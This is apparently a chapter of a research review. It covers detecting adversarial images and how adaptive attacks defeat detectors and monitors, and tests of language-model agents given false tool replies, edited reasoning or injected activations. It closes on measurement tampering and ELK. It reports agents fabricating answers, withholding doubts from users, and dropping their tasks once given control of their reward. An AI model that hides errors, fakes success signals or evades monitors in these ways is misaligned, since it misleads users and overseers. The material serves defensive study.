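The benchmarks in the previous section used images that nobody had designed to evade a detector. An attacker can make small, deliberate changes to an image that cause a neural network to misread it. Some early detectors caught about 98% of such images when the attacker ignored the detector, but failed when the attacker took it into account. Training detectors on attacked images has recovered part of the loss, but has also made them perform somewhat worse on ordinary images.

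### Small changes with large effects

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a network might label a photograph of a horse as a truck, even though the photograph looks unchanged to a person. Researchers limit how far the altered image may be from the original, and call this limit ε. They often measure the distance as the largest change to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and researchers often allow changes of up to 4 or 8, which are hard to see.

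Changes this small can matter because the attacker coordinates them. Suppose a network's score adds some pixel values and subtracts others. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the attacker changes each by 8 steps in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by about 24,600. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 440. Real networks are more complex than this example, but coordinated changes also affect them far more than random noise does.

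An agent that detects an altered image can reject it and use a fallback, which seems easier than labelling the image correctly. Early attacks also made detection easier by leaving statistical traces, but they aimed only to change the label, so the attackers had no reason to remove the traces. A high detection rate against these attacks is therefore weak evidence that the detector will work once an attacker tries to remove the traces. In an adaptive evaluation, researchers design the attack for the particular detector, so the altered image must both fool the classifier and pass the detector.

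### Ten detectors defeated in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against three kinds of simulated attacker. The first did not know a detector was present, the second knew how the designers had trained it but had no copy, and the third had full access to it.

Because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the detectors' designers had, six of the ten detectors did much worse than reported, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. An attacker with full access defeated all ten. Five detectors made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and the other two helped only on simple sets of images.

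One of the methods retrained the classifier with an extra class for attacked images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Attacks designed for the retrained network succeeded every time, and their altered images were on average only 10% further from the originals than those of the other attacks. On small colour photographs, for which the designers had made no claims, this method and a similar one performed poorly even against attackers who didn't know about them. When set to catch 70% of attacks, they also flagged 40% of normal images.

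Attackers could often evade the detector without access to it. They could train a substitute in the same way on similar data, and images that evaded the substitute tended to evade the original.

Carlini and Wagner also found that a detector's apparent robustness depended on how they expressed the attack's goal mathematically. The most obvious formulation often made a detector look much more robust than it was. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust, since the attack may have been poor.

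### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022) gave a more general reason for doubt than these ten failures, which could have been bad luck with particular designs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* proves that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier.

In the proof, a detector either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε on a clean image if it labels that image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The classifier has to give a label every time, and it works as follows:

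1. It runs the detector on the image. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it.
2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, the detector's label for it is correct, because the image is within ε of the original. If the detector rejects it, the search will find an image that the detector accepts, because the original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 from the altered one, and so at most ε from the original, which means the detector's label for it is also correct. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2.

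Suppose images are points on a line, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 6. A detector labels everything up to 1 as "cat" and everything from 5 up as "dog", and rejects everything in between. It is robust at a distance of 4. If an attacker moves the cat to 2, the detector rejects it. The classifier searches from 0 to 4, finds accepted points only between 0 and 1, and correctly labels the image "cat".

The same factor of two appeared in the proofs about corrupted sensors, and Tramèr also draws the parallel with error-correcting codes.

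The search would be far too slow for a real neural network, so the construction is mainly useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. Suppose a new detector is robust on 90% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps. The construction would then give a slow classifier that is robust on 90% of the images against changes of up to 4 steps. The best classifier known at the time, trained without extra data, was robust on about 79%.

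Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Other researchers later broke many of the 14 detectors.

Nobody has built a classifier this slow, so one might really be that good. Tramèr argues against this possibility because a shortage of training data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data. His argument rests on experience, so it makes the 12 claims implausible but doesn't disprove them.

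Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that is within ε/2 of an image the classifier labels differently. It also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust, which raises its false alarm rate.

The theorem applies to altered images that have a correct label. It does not cover unfamiliar images, which a detector should always reject. It also does not cover a monitor that compares the image with data from a second sensor that the attacker cannot tamper with, because that monitor has information that the detector in the proof lacks.

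### Attacks on newer detectors and on agents

Scores for detecting unfamiliar images can also detect attacks. Gursoy and Mansard designed TriScore to be harder to fool by combining three measurements of one network: its energy, how close it is to changing its label, and how much its class probabilities shift when the image is flipped or cropped. Against ten attacks that were not designed to evade it, TriScore had the best average AUROC of 16 methods on each of four networks, although the averages were only 0.62 to 0.72.

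The same study tested an attacker with full access to TriScore. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps, and the threshold gave false alarms on 5% of clean images. The table shows the share of images that the network misclassified and TriScore did not flag.

| Network | Attack ignores TriScore | Best attack aware of TriScore | Attack gives too much weight to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
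| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% | 21.6% |

Swin-T looked the safest of the four networks until the attacker took TriScore into account, when it became the least safe. The attack in the last column concentrated too heavily on evasion and did almost no harm, given that the networks misclassify 15% to 24% of these images without any attack. Someone who tested only that attack might have wrongly concluded that TriScore was robust.

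Several older scores, including energy and maximum class probability, also missed at least 99% of the same altered images, even though the attack had not targeted them. Scores computed from one network therefore provide much less redundancy than the same number of independent detectors would.

An agent that acts repeatedly gives an attacker many chances to do harm. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) altered the images seen by agents playing video games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, one agent normally scored 356 points. Altering each image separately cut this to 34, and coordinating the changes over time cut it to 7. Another attack was designed to keep the observations close to those of normal play, which should make it harder to detect, and it still reduced the score to 35.

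The researchers also attacked agents trained in three ways meant to make them robust. These agents withstood several simpler attacks, but the coordinated attack still reduced their scores substantially. This training changes how an agent responds to false images but does not add a monitor to flag them. The results therefore show how much harm undetected changes can do, but give less evidence about how often a monitor would catch such changes.

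Defences of language models followed a similar pattern in 2025, when many that had stopped fixed attacks failed against attacks adapted to them.

### Training on attacks

Designers can attack a detector while training it, so that it learns to give similar scores to an image and its altered versions. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this helps. The detector learned one class of CIFAR-10 as familiar and had to flag the other nine. The results are averages over all ten choices of familiar class. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps to make unfamiliar images look familiar and familiar ones unfamiliar.

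| Training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| On attacked images | 0.87 | 0.70 |

An AUROC of 0 is worse than guessing, because the detector gives every familiar image a higher suspicion score than every unfamiliar one. For example, suppose familiar images score around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If an attacker can raise every familiar image's score by 1 and lower every unfamiliar image's score by 1, the two groups coincide and the AUROC falls to 0.5. Shifts of 2 make the groups swap places, which lowers the AUROC to 0.08.

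Training on attacks raised the AUROC under attack by 0.70 and lowered it by 0.06 on clean images. Two other strong attacks gave similar results, so the improvement is less likely to have come from a weak test. But the benefit varied widely. The AUROC under attack averaged 0.64 across 11 sets of images, but was only 0.15 on photographs of industrial products.

Detection under attack also depended on the unfamiliar images used in training. Mirzaei and colleagues used an image generator to turn familiar images into similar ones that showed something else. When they replaced the generated images with random noise, the AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.70 to 0.15. Ordinary photographs worked almost as well as the generated images on CIFAR-10, but on handwritten digits they gave an AUROC of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for the generated images. Designers therefore need unfamiliar examples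 that resemble the familiar images closely enough for the detector to learn from them.

The kind of attack used in training also matters. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) trained a detector on unfamiliar images disguised as familiar and on familiar images disguised as unfamiliar. It compared this detector with ATOM, which uses only the first kind of attack in training, and with a detector trained on unfamiliar examples but no attacks. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and a similar set, CIFAR-100, as the unfamiliar ones.

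| Detector | No attack | Unfamiliar images disguised | Familiar images made suspicious | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks in training | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ATOM | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| HALO | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

An attacker might cause false alarms by making familiar images look suspicious. If a robot stops at every alarm, the attacker can stop it at will, and its owner may eventually switch the monitor off.

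On one set of unfamiliar images, HALO did much better than the other two detectors against either kind of attack alone, but no better than chance when the attacker used both. On the five other sets, its AUROC against the combined attack ranged from 0.55 to 0.77. Even at 0.77, a monitor would have many false alarms or many missed detections.

### Secrecy, physical limits and cost

Mirzaei and colleagues' tests suggest that keeping the detector secret, as defenders may argue they could in practice, helps but does not restore normal performance. On the CIFAR-10 task, a detector called Transformaly had an AUROC of 0.98 without an attack. This fell to 0.63 under an attack that could not use the detector's internal workings and to 0 under one with full access. The detector trained on attacks lost much less, falling from 0.87 to 0.86 without access and to 0.70 with it. In Breakout, making the attacker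 practise on a substitute agent raised the agent's score from 7 to 28, still only 8% of its normal score.

A designer can also randomize the detector, so that even an attacker with a copy cannot predict its exact response. At least one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated relied on randomization. Tramèr notes that the theorem extends to randomized detectors, so randomness does not remove the link between detection and classification.

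Secret randomness has worked better when the defender adds it to the physical system, as with the watermark that exposed replayed readings in the water-tank example. An altered photograph contains no such signal unless the defender can put one into the scene.

Physical limits on the attacker could matter more than either kind of secrecy. The image experiments above let the attacker make precise changes to every pixel, which generally requires access to the data between the camera and the network. Someone who can only place an object in front of the camera has much less control but may not need to keep the changes small. In the simple case with scores around 0 and 2, cutting the attacker's reach from 2 to 0.5 would raise the AUROC from 0.08 to 0.76. The experiments do not show how far a real physical limit would reduce that reach.

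Tests of illusory attacks, which forge a plausible history for an agent, give more direct evidence. In CartPole, protecting one sensor from the attacker helped only when that sensor measured the pole and the agent had trained against attacks. A physical limit may therefore help little if it protects the wrong observation.

A detector that cannot stop an attack may still make it harder. In Carlini and Wagner's tests of the two retraining methods, the attacker had to make changes only about 10% larger on handwritten digits and less than 5% larger on colour photographs. A detector can hinder an attacker more when harm builds up gradually. In the water-tank example, CUSUM more than doubled the time that a hidden attacker needed to cause an overflow. An altered image can do its harm in a single step, so forcing the attacker to make slightly larger changes gives nobody extra time to respond.

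## Tests of whether language-model agents notice false inputs

A language-model agent gets its information about the world as text from tools, which may search the web, run a program or have another model read a document. The agent can check a result against facts its model learned in training or by making another observation. Researchers have tested whether agents make these checks using fault injection, the deliberate introduction of faults into a working system. Agents often accepted plausible false results, sometimes after noting in their reasoning that something looked wrong, but they coped better when tools openly failed.

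### False replies from search, sub-agents and code

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested agents built on 14 models. They tried three tools and falsified only the part of each reply that affected the answer:

- **Search:** The agents answered 418 factual questions with a real search engine. Another model rewrote the results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one.
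- **Sub-agent:** The agents had to summarize three documents and could ask a second model to read each one. Each summary they received contained a false main claim.
- **Code:** The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running short programs. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of false replies that reached the agent's final answer. The override rate is the same share, counted only over questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

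| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adopting a false search result can be reasonable, because the facts may have changed since the model's training. Better evidence of misplaced trust is the override rate, which measures how often false results lead a model to change an answer it got right without searching. All 14 models answered correctly without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving false results.

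Implausible replies misled agents less often. The adoption rate fell to 36.9% when the search results contained an invented name or an absurd number, and to 12.6% when they contained the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. In the code tests, agents adopted about half of the wrong results that kept the right sign, even on problems they could solve alone.

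In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2% of false calculations when they came from the code tool but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The gap suggests that agents check a person's arithmetic much more carefully than a program's, although the two conditions differed in other ways, including whether the agent had a tool to call. For search results, the two rates were about the same.

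Agents relied on false inputs most when they could not see the original material. In a harder version of the sub-agent test, a second model read a long document and wrote a report on it. Agents then used the report to answer a multiple-choice question, and they adopted 94.7% of the false claims in these reports. In tasks that required both a retrieved fact and a calculation, false replies from both tools cut accuracy from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

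The search test was hard because the editing removed the right answer from the results, including those of repeat searches. The results agreed with one another, like the five altitude readings that shared the same bias, so the model could detect the error only by using outside information, in this case its own memory. The code test allowed an easier check. Every number was multiplied by the same factor, so the model could have run a program that printed 2 + 2, which would have returned 4.4 for a factor of 1.1.

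### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Some agents noticed a problem and passed on the false reply anyway. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the code runs where these models adopted a false number, their final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of runs for one model and 96% for the other, and contained the correct number in 73% and 64%, respectively. Some of the conflicts mentioned concerned rounding or formatting, so the 88% and 96% figures overstate how often the models detected a problem with the number itself.

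Users rarely learned of these doubts. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of answers containing false content included a warning. One model, Muse Glimmer, produced most of the warnings, and without it the share was 1.5%.

Other models mentioned conflicts less often. Two GPT models did so between 4% and 15% of the time, but their provider releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit doubts.

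Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of three models, and each classifier separated correct from false code output with an AUROC of at least 0.99. However, the classifiers had learned from labelled examples of this kind of corruption, and a monitor in use would have to recognize kinds that its designers had not labelled.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between receiving evidence and acting on it. They tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and hold back from the other, in which the researchers had changed a single detail. In one example, a file's own record listed its version as 2024, while the official registry listed it as 2025.

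Averaged over the 17 models, agents correctly held back about 76% of the time when a tool had failed, counting only pairs in which they could complete the normal task. They held back only 32% of the time when two sources conflicted. In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures to hold back came after a tool had returned evidence of the problem.

An agent that stops too late can do as much harm as one that doesn't stop at all. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

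### When a false source is worse than none

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's fallback matters when its source is false. Their agents answered questions that required facts from several encyclopedia pages. The researchers kept the instructions and available actions the same and varied only the search results, which were correct, absent or shuffled. Shuffled results came from other pages related to the question, not the one the agent searched for.

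The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, from 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of questions that would need shuffled results for the agent to do equally well with or without search, assuming that each question's results are either entirely correct or entirely shuffled.

| Model | Correct results | No results | Shuffled results | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
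| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |

GPT-4o answered the most questions correctly without search, so bad search results could lower its score the most. It would score higher without search if more than about a fifth of questions had shuffled results, while Llama would still benefit from search unless nearly all of them did. The scores do not distinguish a wrong answer from a failure to finish within the eight permitted steps, so they measure the total harm but not how often agents accepted a false page.

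False results did much more harm when they continued across searches. When only the first search returned a false result, Qwen scored 39.1, not far below its score with correct results. It scored 9.5 when every search returned a wrong page on a closely related subject.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict failure from the first search alone. Their classifier used simple features, such as how many words the question shared with the result. It had an AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen and 0.85 for Llama. For Qwen, the AUROC fell to 0.52, close to chance, when later searches returned correct pages. An alarm based on the first search would therefore stop many runs that could have recovered.

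Expressions of doubt did not reliably predict whether an agent would resist false clues. An agent can write that it is unsure and still search for the next one. Qwen's runs were more likely to fail when its first step contained more hedging words.

One repair accepted a search result only if repeated queries gave consistent replies. At a high rate of corruption, it rejected nearly all of the false results given to Qwen and let none through, but the final answers improved only modestly because rejecting a result leaves the agent with only its existing knowledge. Even perfect detection could be expected to raise Qwen's score only from 4.7 to about 22, and Llama's from 0.1 to about 3. The repair made Llama's performance worse.

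### Partial data and refused access

Tools also fail by accident. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a test bed with real files and databases, into which the researchers introduced nine kinds of fault. They ran four agents on 30 tasks, for a total of 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Every task had another route to the right answer. An independent model compared each final answer with the known result and classed it as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure.

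| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or otherwise degraded data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run, an agent received only half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The rows it received were accurate, so nothing in them looked wrong.

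The 38.3% figure probably understates the risk from incomplete data. In about a third of the runs it covers, the fault never occurred or changed nothing, for example because the reply had only one row. If none of the fabrications came from that third, the rate in the remaining runs was about 56%.

Kaynar and colleagues varied the content of the reply while keeping the task and the point of failure the same, to check that the content was responsible for the agents' behavior. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs and an explicit refusal in 16.0%. A valid but empty reply led to fabrication in 19.8%.

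Agents seldom questioned the data. When the tool returned partial or malformed output, in 91% of runs they repeated the request at most once. Repeating it would not have helped, because the same fault would have recurred. With a database, for example, an agent could instead have asked for the number of rows and compared it with the number it received. The test bed's fault could not shorten a one-row reply, so the count would have arrived intact and revealed that rows were missing.

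When the researchers had agents choose actions without first reasoning in writing, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of all faulted runs, while the share of correct answers hardly changed.

### Edits to a model's own text

A language model also reads what it has written so far, because each new word depends on the words before it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested what happens when someone changes that text while the model is still writing. As the model answered a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" in its answer with another word, such as "scarf". Cetoli tested 19 open models with 100 questions and 101 substitutes, for a total of 191,900 trials.

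The experiment measured surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word it wrote. After a substitution, average surprisal rose in every model, by 0.06 to 0.54. This means the models typically gave the next few words a probability 6% to 42% lower than they gave words in an untouched answer.

Models wrote that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, depending on the model. They wrote that one word had replaced another in fewer than 0.1% of all replies. More often, they explained the odd word as a typing error, a joke of their own or a mistake by the user. Most commonly, they became incoherent or fixated on the word, which happened in 62% to 97% of replies. Some models still recovered, including one that wrote that Australia's capital was "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself.

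Surprisal acts as a residual here, but any strange word raises it, whether the cause is tampering or a user's typo. Ordinary text also varies in surprisal, so the average rise does not establish how well a surprisal-based alarm would work.

The models had little reason to suspect tampering, and the program kept altering their explanations. One model tried to report the problem and wrote that "lantern" had replaced "lantern". The 0.1% rate is therefore weak evidence about what a model could report if someone warned it and left its report alone.

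In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models could tell when written reasoning had been altered. They altered the reasoning in half of the cases and warned the models that someone might have changed it. The models' accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than chance. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

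Models had even more trouble locating the edit, unless it was conspicuous. When told that the reasoning contained one irrelevant extra step, they found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. They located a deleted or reworded step less than 10% of the time. Overlooking a rewording may do little harm if the meaning stays the same, but a deleted step can change the conclusion.

Models detected changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own. This suggests that they relied on oddities in the text rather than on any memory of having written it. An earlier informal study by Cywiński and colleagues (2025), which Napa and colleagues summarize, also found that models rarely flagged edits to their reasoning. The models were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

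### Changes to a model's internal activity

An experimenter can also change a network's activations, the numbers that represent what it is processing, instead of the text it reads. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added activations associated with a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. For the concept of capital letters, for example, he subtracted the model's activations on a control text from its activations on text in capitals.

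Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and they almost never reported an injection when there was none. In successful trials, the model reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into Claude's reply. On the next turn, Claude said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to have compared its text with its earlier internal activity, and Lindsey defeated the comparison by altering both. Few ordinary attackers could do this, because it requires access to the network while it runs.

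Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that injecting a concept into a small Llama model made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so a "yes" was not evidence that it had detected the injection. This bias is a simpler explanation for apparent success in yes-or-no tests. It does not alone explain how Claude named the right concept, although injecting a concept may also make a model more likely to say its name.

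The same small model did better on questions where a general bias towards "yes" would not help. When asked which of ten sentences had received an injection, it was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It lost this ability when the injection came later in the network's processing.

According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald (2026) examined another explanation: an injected concept may make the ordinary text in front of the model seem unusual, and the model may be reacting to that mismatch. The same paper cites training by Rivera and Africa (2026) that raised detection accuracy to as much as 95.5% with no false alarms. The trained model named 71.2% of concepts that were not used in that training. Poor detection in an ordinary model may therefore reflect a lack of training more than a fixed limit, but these results concern injected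 activations, not false text.

### Remedies

The cheapest remedy is an instruction. Yang and colleagues tried three with six models.

| Instruction | Search: false replies adopted | Search: accuracy with true replies | Code: false replies adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 40.2% |
| Compare replies with your own knowledge | 67.6% | 90.9% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting replies with more tool calls | 70.0% | 94.2% | 30.4% |
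| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.6% |

The first instruction reduced adoption of false results most in search but also led agents to reject true results. Asking for more tool calls did not have this side effect, but it could not help much in search because further searches returned the same false answer. It cut adoption by about a quarter in the code tests, where a second program could expose the fault.

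Labeling search results by reliability had a small effect. Agents adopted 70.3% of false results labeled low-reliability and 74.9% of those labeled high-reliability. A provider would also need to know which label to attach. Training was no more effective. The best result came from training a Qwen model to prefer answers that did not adopt false replies, which lowered adoption by 4.7 percentage points but also lowered accuracy with true replies by 1.7 points.

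Kaynar and colleagues found that telling agents to admit when data was unavailable reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%. This instruction can only work if the agent notices that data is missing, and it did not help with truncated data, where fabrication went from 38% to 40%.

Their best remedy was a separate monitor that combined a second model with checks in ordinary code. The second model could suggest a different approach after an error appeared. Before the agent submitted its answer, the code checked whether the answer's main figures appeared in the tools' output and recalculated totals from the data. The monitor could ask for one revision but could not block the answer.

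With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. An early version that only asked a model whether an answer was fabricated rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, so the checks in code were important. But the final monitor reduced fabrication on truncated data only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If an agent adds up half the rows of a table, recalculating the total from those rows gives the same wrong figure.

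A different problem arises when the agent's own action succeeds but the tool reports an error. Suppose an agent tells a server to send a welcome message, and the connection times out after the server has sent it. If the agent simply tries again, the customer gets two messages. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and its tools, that handles such cases as follows:

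1. It gives each action a key, so that a server that supports such keys can ignore a repeated request.
2. If the reply is ambiguous, it waits briefly and then checks whether the intended result exists.
3. It repeats the action only if the check finds that the result is missing.
4. If the check is inconclusive, it does not repeat the action.

The researchers compared this method with immediate retrying in a simulator, using one small Gemini model and 25 runs per condition. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent repeated an action it should have taken only once.

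| Frequency of faults | Customer task: retry at once | Customer task: check first | Invoice task: retry at once | Invoice task: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

At the highest fault rate, checking first also raised success on the customer task from 64% to 100%. In a separate comparison, checking without retrying did about as well as the full method, so most of the benefit came from checking.

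The check works because it reads the state of the world independently of the tool's reply. It has to test every part of the intended result, since an invoice record may exist but lack an amount. Some databases take time to show a change, so a check made too soon can miss a completed action and lead the agent to repeat it. If someone tampers with the records that show success, the check will read the false records.

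### How far the results carry to stronger models

None of these experiments included the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Some required access to a model's reasoning text or internal activity, which outside researchers usually have only for open models.

| Kind of test | Most capable models included |
|---|---|
| False replies from tools | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6 (search only) |
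| Shuffled search results | GPT-4o |
| Tool faults | DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Knowing when to hold back | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Edited reasoning | Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and two other open models |
| Substituted words | Open models of up to about 72 billion parameters |
| Injected concepts | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |

The most relevant evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested four stronger models on 90 of the search questions. These models adopted between 49% and 59% of the plausible false answers. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the false answer 33% to 40% of the time. Both ranges are below the averages for the original 14 models. But the samples were small, and the uncertainty ranges for the switching rates ran from about 14% to 55%.

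More capable models were not reliably better at resisting false inputs. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a fast model in the original group, adopted 41% of plausible false search results, a smaller share than any of the four stronger models, although it answered the full set of questions. In the tool-fault tests, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly at similar rates, but Haiku fabricated in 19.0% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but held back less reliably.

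A stronger model will probably resist more false replies that contradict common knowledge or simple arithmetic, because it has more knowledge to check them against. It has no such advantage with a company's sales records or a private document it has never seen. Even a very capable agent needs a row count, a second copy or some other independent source to detect that half of a table is missing, and it has to decide to consult that source.

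The researchers also chose the faults in advance, so the rates may understate the risk from an attacker who tailors false replies to a particular agent.

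## Experiments on detecting false signs of success

The tests in the previous section falsified facts that an agent needed for its work, while other experiments falsify the evidence that the work succeeded. A person checking the agent may see only that evidence, but the agent's neural network may contain information that the evidence is false. Researchers have extracted this information with some success, mostly in artificial tests where the network had not been trained to hide it. When researchers gave learning agents control over their own reward, the agents often stopped doing the task.

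### The diamond in the vault

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. A neural network predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, because a robber will have left a fake, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. The picture is the same in all three cases, but to predict it accurately, the network may have had to compute what would happen to the diamond.

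Researchers call getting this information out of the network eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. An obvious method is to train the network on human-labelled examples to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" However, people can label only the cases they understand, where the true answer is also what a person watching the cameras would believe. A network that learned to report that belief would get every training example right, but would wrongly answer "yes" when someone made the cameras show a diamond that wasn't there.

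Reading a network in this way is different from the agent itself noticing a false success. Here, an agent has noticed if the information changes what it does, for example by making it check the vault. An overseer (a person or program that supervises the agent) can use the information even if it never affects the agent's behaviour. In the tests of false tool replies, classifiers could use a model's internal activity to tell right from wrong output, although the models often passed on the wrong output.

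If the network predicts the measurements a plan would produce, an overseer may also be able to examine the prediction and act before the agent carries out the plan.

### Asking whether the reason is the usual one

ARC proposes a method called mechanistic anomaly detection, which does not require the network to answer questions:

1. The overseer collects trusted examples in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was in the vault.
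2. The overseer finds an explanation of how the network's internal calculations lead to that prediction.
3. When the network predicts a picture of the diamond in a new case, the overseer tests whether the same explanation applies and raises an alarm if it does not.

In the trusted examples, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. A network that models the robbery should therefore compute its prediction differently than it does in the trusted examples.

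Most scores for unfamiliar inputs measure whether an input looks unusual, whereas this method measures whether the network processes it unusually. These can differ, because a network may process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one in a strange way. The method could still raise false alarms, for example if a guard took the diamond out for cleaning and put it back, because the picture would be correct but for a new reason.

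ARC had no satisfactory definition of an "explanation" and thought that finding explanations in real networks might be impossible. Experiments have therefore used simpler substitutes, such as patterns in a network's activations.

### A benchmark for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first test beds for this problem. Measurement tampering means changing the measurements of an outcome so that it looks achieved when it is not. Each of the four data sets pairs a desired outcome with several measurements of it.

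| Data set | Desired outcome | Measurements | Example of a fake success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | A "diamond" stays in a list during a short Python program | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | The program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and fakes the other two readings |
| Stories | An AI in a story makes a required profit | An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines transactions | The AI plans a fake website, fake records and fake voices |
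| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Whether an edited version has three features that the condition would add | Other conditions add similar features |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | The program's test results | A program meant to add two numbers doubles the first, which passes tests of 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

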